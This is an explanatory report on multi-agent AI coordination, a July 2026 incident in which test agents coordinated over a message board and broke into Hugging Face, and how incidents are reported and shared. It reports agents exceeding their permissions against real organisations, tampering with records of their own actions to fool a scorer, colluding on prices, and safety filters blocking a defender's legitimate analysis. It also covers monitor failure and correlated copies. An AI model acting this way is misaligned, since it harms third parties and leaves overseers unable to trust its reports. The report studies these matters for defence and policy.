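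Copies can also cooperate when their instructions make them rivals. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same, and told each to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. All the sellers gained from high prices, whereas only one programming language could win in the conflict over the server.

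### Copies with the same task

Anthropic also tested whether copies find more software flaws by working together. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects. For comparison, it assigned independent agents to separate sections of the projects' core code.

With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (9.9 per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (3.2 per million). But about half of the group's finds were outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to look. In the core code alone, the group found about 5 flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The group also missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

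The Cooperative AI Foundation expects coordination to matter more in a real attack. Agents working in parallel can do more before the defenders respond, and an agent that finds a weakness can tell the others where to look for similar ones.

Cooperation is harder when agents depend on each other's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents 980, but they merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on each other's files and merged most of their changes. Appointing one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

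In another experiment, groups of four copies had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but the full set of facts, including those known to only one member, favoured the right one. Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17–36%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in combining the facts.

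The best evidence that copies can work together on a large scale comes from mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. One agent led and 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. In an earlier project with the same aim, Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done.

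The 1,000 agents had a common goal, an assigned leader and a list of 60 statements to prove. A computer checked each proof, so a mistaken or dishonest agent couldn't easily mislead the rest. A rogue AI could supply the goal and the leader, but it would have no similar way to check a report about a government's plans.

Weaker models have done much worse in teams. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent, all running GPT-4.1. At most one system beat the single agent, and the other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 percentage points lower. In *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), teams of 3 to 20 agents played an online role-playing game, and the best of four models completed 52% of the game's tasks. Teams often confused their roles or lost track of shared plans. The Fermat proof suggests that stronger models with better tools can overcome at least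 some of these problems.

### Correlated failure

Copies that think alike can hinder each other by making the same choices. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Suppose 30 copies each choose one of 30 rooms to search. If 18 choose the same room and the other 12 each choose a different one, they search 13 rooms. If they choose at random, they search about 19 on average. If they use a shared list to divide up the rooms, they can search all 30.

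Agents that make similar choices can also overwhelm a shared system. In one run, Anthropic's agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

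Correlated failure means many copies fail together because they share a weakness. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of turning harmful in a certain situation. If the chances are independent, about ten copies will turn harmful, and almost never more than 25. If the copies always behave alike, there is a 99% chance that none turns harmful and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases, but a defence that can contain at most 25 harmful copies has a 1% chance of failing in the second case and almost no chance of failing in the first.

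The Cooperative AI Foundation describes two ways this could happen. A harmful idea could spread from agent to agent, or many agents could separately encounter the same trigger, for example in a company's shared code. The second way requires no secret plan or messages between copies. Evidence on the first is mixed. Some of the July agents reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers were, but a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which the foundation cites, found that such spread is easy to prevent for now. The foundation cautions that realistic spread may be hard to simulate.

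Shared weaknesses would also help the defenders. A trick that fools one copy of a rogue AI may fool the rest, so a defender who discovers one can help others by sharing it. But defenders who all rely on one model share its weaknesses too. Three monitoring systems that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 0.1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they are copies that always make the same mistakes. The foundation recommends that a monitor be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family.

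### Cooperation across runs and versions

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found agents cooperating across tests that were meant to be separate. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

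One agent left public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The offer may have been self-interested, since a collaborator could have helped the first agent too. AISI warns that it saw only a few such events, under unusual conditions, and that it doesn't know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

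The unauthorised activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert. In Anthropic's experiments, the conflict over the server lasted four hours and the games lasted 12 hours. None of these tests lasted long enough for copies to compete over which of them would keep running for months, or to discover that they had different long-term aims. The researchers also chose the agents' tasks, whereas copies of a rogue AI would act on whatever aims they had acquired in training.

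The copies' aims could unite or divide them. OpenAI trained its July agents to collaborate. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that if developers instead reward each agent for its own contribution to a team, agents may learn to free ride and claim credit for others' work.

A plan that took years would also have to survive changes of model. A rogue AI that trained a more capable successor would need to give it the intended aims, which the rogue AI's own developers had failed to do. Even successive versions from one company can behave very differently. In the conflict over the server, Opus 4.6 left dozens of episodes unresolved, while Opus 4.8 settled most of its episodes within two hours. The AI could avoid this risk by running only copies of its existing weights, but it might then fall behind defenders using newer models.

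## Sharing warnings about AI attacks in 2026

Defenders also had trouble coordinating during the July 2026 incident. OpenAI employees saw agents exchanging messages about six weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face. After the attack, the two companies took a week to realise that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

### What each company knew

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

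| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | – |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags a scan of the internal network. On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue | – |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of a software server, rebuild it and restart the tests | – |
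| 11–13 July | – | Agents break in |
| 16 July | – | Discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe | – |
| 19 July | Starts stopping the tests after a new alert | – |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | Says publicly that its agents carried out the attack | – |

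OpenAI could have recognised the danger before 11 July without hearing from anyone else, because the agents ran on its own systems. The staff who investigated the 27 June alert identified the message board. But the leaders responsible for responding to the break-in on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand the significance of the messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Rebuilding the server happened to erase the board, but agents had a new one running by 8 July.

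A security engineer would have seen a break-in and a damaged server to repair. Researchers who study whether models pursue their developers' aims might have worried more that agents were breaking rules together. OpenAI now says such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. It plans to define which warning signs staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. The CIA officers who read the cables about the hijackers also needed someone with a clear duty to act.

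OpenAI was faster to report a software flaw the agents had used. It told JFrog, which makes the server software, on 6 July, a day after finding the break-in. Software companies have reported flaws to each other for decades, so staff knew what to send and to whom.

This account comes mostly from OpenAI. The outside investigators agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or response, as Mission Local reported. Stopping the tests in June might not have prevented the attack, because the main model had probably already learned to look for partners and OpenAI might have restarted the tests with the same model.

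### A week to make the connection

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses AI to pick out suspicious events in security records. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack code and the filters couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run, and the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

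Filters meant to hinder attackers had therefore slowed a defender, while the attacking agents ran with reduced safeguards. In updates to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. Companies could arrange such access before an attack.

Hugging Face told the police and, on 16 July, the public. In its post, the company advised users to replace their access keys but didn't name the outside accounts or addresses that the agents had used. Publishing these threat indicators could have helped other victims search their records, but it could also have revealed to an unknown attacker what the investigators had found.

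On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face recognised two of them and said that its own investigation had turned up the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. After comparing indicators, the companies could see that they were probably investigating the same event.

An earlier comparison would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have helped OpenAI. On 19 July agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems, and about five and a half hours passed between that day's alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If Hugging Face had already found the server's address by 17 July and told OpenAI, OpenAI's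 staff could have started searching two days sooner.

OpenAI admitted its role quickly but took longer to give details. AI executives publicly demanded more information, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, four weeks after Hugging Face published a detailed account with code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report left out the instructions it had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Other developers would need these instructions to judge whether their own tests could go wrong in the same way.

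In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI's admission may have made it less embarrassing for them to come forward, or prompted them to check their records. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

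### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already had a private channel for warnings, the Frontier Model Forum. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information, after a year of work with their experts and lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

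The agreement covers three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards)
- threats to models, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety measures and information about security flaws. The Forum says this has made members' models safer but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each company contributes.

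Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. For example, a company could use a rival's report of a jailbreak to train its model to resist the jailbreak, but not to improve the model's coding. This restriction reduces what the sender loses by sharing. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

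Those fears matter more for some reports than for others. Sharing a jailbreak does a company fairly little harm, because the same trick often works on other companies' models too. A company that reports a break-in by its own agents may face lawsuits and reveal how capable its unreleased models are. In the repeated game between two banks, a larger loss from disclosure made cooperation harder to sustain. Developers are therefore likely to share jailbreaks more readily than news of their own agents escaping.

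Antitrust law also limits what rivals can discuss, because it forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. The Forum designed its exchange to comply, but it hasn't said what information its lawyers have kept out. Companies can easily justify sharing a hacker's address, but they would find it harder to justify sharing release dates or prices. A court might treat a joint promise to delay dangerous models as an agreement to restrict supply. The 2015 Act protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange threat indicators, but this protection would probably not cover a joint delay.

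Competitors have a stronger reason to share information about an attack when it threatens every company's sales. Armbruster's *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were sharing methods for detecting distillation attacks, which copy a model's abilities.

OpenAI and Hugging Face couldn't have shared information under the Forum's agreement because Hugging Face wasn't a member. The Forum plans to try sharing with other companies, starting with leading AI developers. After the attack, more than 40 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Cisco, joined the new OpenSecure AI Alliance. They said they intended to share information about threats, according to HWSW's *AI-biztonsági szövetség alakult az Nvidia vezetésével* (2026).

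In September, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also begun working together on safety. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes their plan for a standards body without government oversight. Because there are several groups and their members only partly overlap, a victim may still not know where to send a warning.

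### Anthropic's warning in November 2025

A model's developer can sometimes warn victims who have noticed nothing themselves. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions.

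Each target could see only the activity on its own network. Anthropic received the hackers' requests to Claude, so it could see that the attacks belonged to one campaign. Ten separate firms can get that kind of combined view only by pooling their logs. But a developer loses that view if hackers download a model and run it on their own computers. In July 2026 Hugging Face at first couldn't tell which kind of model its attackers were using.

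Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It investigated for ten days, during which it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly about two months after detecting it. Security researchers complained that its report didn't include addresses or file fingerprints that others could search for. Anthropic may have given these to the victims it knew about, but any victims it had missed didn't get them.

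### The US government's new groups

In mid-July 2026 the White House announced a coordination group for AI developers and essential services such as hospitals, financial institutions and energy networks. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), members are meant to tell each other about software flaws that AI finds and avoid duplicating work. The White House cyber director didn't say which developers had joined. The group focuses on software flaws, so it isn't an obvious place for a developer to report that its own agents have escaped.

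On 4 October President Trump announced a broader task force, the Super Intelligence Force, meant to coordinate the government's work with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. But CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

Leaving out CISA could cause legal as well as practical problems. A company that sent an indicator directly to the task force instead of through CISA's parent department might lose the 2015 Act's protection from lawsuits.

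On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage companies in critical industries to report AI attacks without fearing legal consequences, and standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes these as ideas under discussion, not new rules. The 2015 Act already gives companies that report attacks some legal protection, but only temporarily.

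*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recommends a more ambitious step, a permanent AI threat fusion center to connect government with AI companies. Developers know what their unreleased models can do, while intelligence agencies often know more about who might misuse them, but much of what the agencies know is classified. Hersman is especially concerned about biological threats, for which government and industry have no established way to share information.

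Hersman's main example is from June 2026, when the government made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and a version of it with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying the weakness that prompted it was narrow, and restored both models after nearly three weeks. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went.

But the same episode gives developers a reason to distrust a fusion center. A company may say less about a weakness if officials can respond by withdrawing its product. The 2015 Act addresses a similar fear by restricting how governments may use threat indicators against the companies that supply them. A fusion center would probably need a similar restriction, with an exception for dangers serious enough to require immediate action.

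### Reporting duties that missed the July attack

Some states require reports instead of relying on trust. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But a California official said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

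Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the attack may have fallen outside the laws of California, New York and Illinois. All three laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three of these require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

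An incident has to meet every part of the fourth definition. Arnold and Llerena thought the July agents might have used deception, and the test wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company. An increased risk of catastrophe was harder to establish, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Investigators later found that agents had tampered with records of their own actions. This strengthens the case for deception, although the agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer.

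A developer may have to investigate for weeks before it knows whether an incident meets these conditions. The international rules for disease outbreaks avoid some of this delay, because a government must report an outbreak it judges serious and unusual without waiting for a certain number of deaths. Arnold and Llerena want AI laws to cover unexpected behaviour and security failures that have not yet harmed anyone. When a full report would interfere with the response, a company could send a short notice first.

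The deadline's starting point matters more than its length. The table shows when a report would have been due if the law had covered the incident.

| Event that starts the clock | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Discovery of the server break-in on 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

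The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Only a 72-hour deadline counted from one of the first two events would have required a report before then. If the deadlines had been counted from 20 July, OpenAI's public statement the next day would have come before either of them.

Even an early report to California would have gone first to state officials, not to Hugging Face. According to Counsel Stack's text of the law, such reports are exempt from public-records requests, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. A potential victim therefore gets a warning only if an official recognises the danger and decides to share the warning.

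OpenAI also notified EU authorities about the incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its AI law, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A broader duty could produce more reports than officials can handle. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, reports that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were working with outside researchers to examine tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. If officials received 30,000 reports and spent half an hour on each, they would need 15,000 hours, which is more than eight people could work full time in a year.

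The Frontier Model Forum recommends mandatory reports for clearly defined serious incidents and voluntary sharing for near misses. Its members would have to write the mandatory reports, so they have an interest in defining "serious incident" narrowly. But the Forum's concern about combining the two systems is reasonable, because a company might tell nobody about a near miss if telling a rival also obliged it to report to a regulator.

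### Public alerts in November and December

Public alerts can reach organisations that don't belong to any sharing group. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

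| Public warning | Activity began or came to light | Warning issued | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on the spying campaign | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Two months |
| Hugging Face on the attack by OpenAI's agents | 11 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Five days |
| NCSC on AI-assisted attacks | September 2026 | 24 November 2026 | Eight to twelve weeks |
| FBI on attacks against infrastructure | October 2026 or earlier | 5 December 2026 | At least five weeks |

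The table shows how long an organisation might have waited if it relied on public warnings, but it doesn't show that the NCSC and FBI were careless. They had to recognise a pattern across many victims, whereas Hugging Face was describing a single attack on its own systems. The agencies may also have warned some organisations privately before they told the public.

After such delays, a list of the attackers' addresses would be little use. In the earlier example, where attackers keep each server for ten days on average, about 3% of addresses would still be in use after five weeks and fewer than 1% after eight. General advice stays useful for longer. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. An organisation with enough staff could act on that advice immediately, but a small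 town with no security specialist might need money or outside help first.

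## Using AI to make sharing and coordination cheaper

A warning is of little use to a town if nobody there has time to read it, search the records and fix any problems they find. AI can do some of that work, and some of the work senders do before they issue a warning. The results so far are mixed, and some of the reasons defenders don't share information have little to do with workload.

### Turning reports into searchable indicators

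Defenders write much of what they know in prose, but security equipment can't search for an address that is in a paragraph, so someone has to extract the indicators and put them into a standard format such as STIX. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes several systems that use language models to do this. In a survey for *A SoK for SoCs*, 13 of 18 practitioners said extracting indicators from noisy data was a recurring problem.

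The same paper tested three language models on sandbox reports, which list what a suspicious program did on an isolated computer. The reports contained 1,472 real indicators. For comparison, it also tested two fixed rules, one permissive and one restrictive. Its counts of false entries imply that both rules found nearly all the real indicators.

| Method | Share of listed entries that were real | Share of real indicators found |
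|---|---|---|
| Permissive rule | 9% | Nearly all |
| Restrictive rule | 41% | Nearly all |
| Three language models | 51–78% | 25–31% |

The restrictive rule listed about 3,600 entries, while the models listed roughly 470 to 900. A company that blocks addresses automatically might prefer a model's shorter list, but an analyst hunting for an intruder would do better with the rule, because every model left out more than two-thirds of the real indicators. Sandbox reports differ from an analyst's prose, so the figures may not apply to written warnings.

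*CTI2TTP* (2026) points out that indicators often become obsolete within days because attackers can easily replace an address or alter a file. Attackers' techniques change more slowly but are harder to extract, because a report may describe a technique without naming it. In the sandbox test, 21 reports contained evidence of "masquerading", in which malicious software poses as something legitimate, and all three models missed it. *CTI2TTP* proposes a system that suggests many techniques, then checks each against a passage in the report. Users can make the check stricter to remove more invented techniques, but this also removes more real ones.

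Some errors are hard to spot. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) describes a model that reported a commit ID, which identifies a saved version of a program's source code, as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Both are long strings of letters and digits. A defender who searched for that fingerprint would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the network was clean.

*SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) found that small models often repeat text from their instructions as if it were a discovery. Stronger models make fewer such errors, but the remaining ones tend to be close to real indicators and may need closer checking. For example, if a weak model makes 100 errors in 1,000 entries and a quick look catches 90, 10 get through. If a stronger model makes only 20 errors in the same number of entries but a quick look catches just five, 15 get through.

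### Redaction, translation, alerts and declassification

AI can also help remove personal or secret details before a company shares a report, but small error rates add up. If a tool finds 99% of names and a report contains 50, there is about a 40% chance that it misses at least one. A tool that deletes anything doubtful would leak less, but it might also delete the information recipients most need, such as a server address.

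Translation is most useful for warnings that cross borders. WHO staff who scan local news for signs of outbreaks need only a rough translation to decide which stories to look at more closely. They need a better one before they act, because a translation that confuses "suspected" with "confirmed" could lead them to treat a rumour as an outbreak.

The best example so far of using AI to sort alerts is Hugging Face's use of AI agents to analyse the July 2026 attack. The agents clearly saved time, but it is unclear how many important events they overlooked. A company can estimate that number only if someone regularly checks a random sample of what the software discarded.

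Declassification involves similar sorting, with higher stakes. The US State Department has tested a model trained on reviewers' past decisions about old diplomatic cables. If such a model agreed with reviewers on 98% of 100,000 cables, it would still disagree on 2,000. Those might be harmless cables it kept secret or sensitive ones it released, and the agreement rate doesn't show how many are of each kind. Reviewers could let the model clear routine cables and read the doubtful ones themselves, but they would have to trust it to identify which are doubtful.

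### Comparing lists without exchanging them

Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, lets two banks find out which suspicious addresses appear in both their logs without showing each other the rest. The example below shows one version, with small numbers in place of real addresses.

1. Bank A has seen addresses 2, 6 and 13 and chooses 3 as its secret power. It raises each address to that power, divides by 23 and keeps the remainders, which are 8, 9 and 12. It sends these to Bank B.
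2. Bank B chooses 5 as its secret power and does the same to A's numbers. It returns the results, 16, 8 and 18, in the same order.
3. Bank B has seen addresses 6 and 9. It scrambles them with its own power and sends A the results, 2 and 8.
4. Bank A scrambles those numbers with its power and gets 8 and 6.
5. Bank A compares 16, 8 and 18 with 8 and 6. Only 8 is on both lists, and it came from A's second address, so both banks have seen address 6.

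The method works because raising a number to the third power and then the fifth gives the same result as doing it in the opposite order. With numbers this small, either bank could find the other's secret by trying every possibility, so real systems use very large ones.

*Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) describes a form of private set intersection in which one party learns the overlap and the other learns only the length of the first party's list. A stricter variant reveals only how many entries match. Even a list's length may show how many attacks a bank has noticed, and *Private Set Intersection* (2019) calls hiding the length a challenging problem. A dishonest bank could also add addresses it has never seen, such as those of a rival's likely suppliers, to find out whether they are in the rival's log.

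*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) extends the idea to many institutions. Its method reveals an internet address only if at least *t* of *N* participants have seen it. This could also ease legal worries, because privacy law may treat internet addresses as personal information. The paper tests the method on network logs from several institutions.

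The computing work grows roughly in proportion to *t*² × *M* × C(*N*, *t*), where *M* is the size of the data and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* participants from *N*. With a threshold of three, ten institutions form 120 possible groups and thirty form 4,060, so tripling the membership raises the work about 34-fold. This is much less than earlier methods required, but it is still a reason to limit the number of participants.

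A threshold also hides anything that only one member has seen. This is a serious loss because threat feeds rarely list the same addresses. Defenders can use private set intersection to confirm that several of them face the same intruder, but not to learn about a server that only one of them has noticed.

### Training a detector without exchanging records

Comparing addresses doesn't help against an intruder who uses a new address for each victim. The victims might still recognise the intruder's behaviour, and federated learning lets them train a detector together without sharing their records. A coordinator sends each party the same model. Each party trains it on its own records and returns the changes to the model's weights. The coordinator averages these changes, adds the average to the weights and sends out the new version. If a weight is 0.50 and three banks return changes of +0.10, +0.04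 and −0.02, the average is +0.04 and the new weight is 0.54. The parties repeat this process many times.

Each party's update depends on its records, so the update can reveal something about those records. In a gradient inversion attack, an attacker who obtains an update tries to reconstruct the records behind it. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to guess whether a particular record was in the training data. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) tested both attacks and found that ordinary federated learning leaked information. When the parties encrypted their updates so that the coordinator could add them up without reading them, the attacks did little better than random guessing.

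Researchers disagree about how serious the leak is in practice. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) notes a gap between laboratory demonstrations and the risk in realistic systems. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that participants can detect a malicious coordinator's tampering before they start training, so such attacks don't seriously threaten practical systems. Records are also harder to reconstruct when each update blends many of them.

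Parties can protect themselves further by adding random noise to their updates, and the coordinator can discount unusual updates in case a member is planting false data. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that combining these protections particularly harms detection of rare attacks. If only one bank in ten has encountered a new attack, its accurate update may look as unusual as a false one. Suppose that bank returns a change of +1 and the other nine return 0. The average is 0.1, but a coordinator that uses the median to guard against false data gets 0, so the bank's update has no effect on the shared model. Groups of AI agents made a similar mistake when they ignored facts that only one member had.

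### Six days and 1.2 million entries

The outside investigation of OpenAI's July agents is a good test of whether AI can help with sharing, because OpenAI gave the investigators far more evidence than they could read. Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 records of agents' work and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of the entries were fragments of some 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were individual messages.

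If the 1,300 records averaged only a million tokens each (about 750,000 words), one person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. During their six days at OpenAI, the investigators instead used AI agents to search the material, spending roughly $400,000 in credits that the company provided for free. That is about $6 for each hour a person would have needed to read it.

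The agents then produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people had to check. The summaries were often hard to understand and left out the most important findings, and some errors went unnoticed for a time. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reviewing. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have completed a similar investigation in six days without AI.

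Random checks can make this kind of work more reliable with modest effort. If investigators check 100 randomly chosen claims against the original records and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the claims are wrong. Random checks work less well for claims about motives, because the checker has to read a long stretch of the record to judge each one.

AI also had no effect on what OpenAI was willing to share. The company agreed with the investigators in advance on the questions and the period, and kept the right to remove non-public information from their report.

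### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Software security now has a similar problem on a much larger scale. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes a running count. The figures below are from Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
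|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check. Many confirmed flaws hadn't reached maintainers at all, because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It wanted to share and had no rivalry with the maintainers, but its warnings were still delayed.

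Anthropic also keeps a public ledger. It publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each finding and reveals the details only after the maintainers have had time to respond. Anyone can then confirm that the details match the hash. Patrick Garrity examined the ledger in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

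Garrity called the result "a staggering failure" and noted that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September. But fixing had not stalled. Anthropic's own count of patched flaws, which includes fixes by maintainers who never replied, rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period, though 629 is only 12% of the reports. Garrity had himself recorded the figure of 421 in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own software without appearing in the ledger, and that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. More than half of the 4,866 reports entered that category after early September, so many maintainers may have had only weeks to respond.

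The ledger's duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in those two months. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate is a finding that matched another of Anthropic's own. The models were repeating each other's work, as the July agents did when they built a second message board, and some of the repeats reached maintainers. Garrity instead attributes the rise to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, which does not fit Anthropic's definition.

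Maintainers also often judge findings to be less serious than the models rate them. In Garrity's September review, Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. By November, the curl project had published 34 of the 45 reports it received from Anthropic. Of those 34, it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. These results are compatible with Anthropic's 94.2% confirmation rate, because that rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed and includes real bugs that maintainers don't consider worth fixing.

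AI can write patches too, but they need checking. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested how well ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could fix six complex flaws in real software. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests without removing the underlying fault. Newer models may do better, and results from six difficult flaws are weak evidence of how well models fix routine ones.

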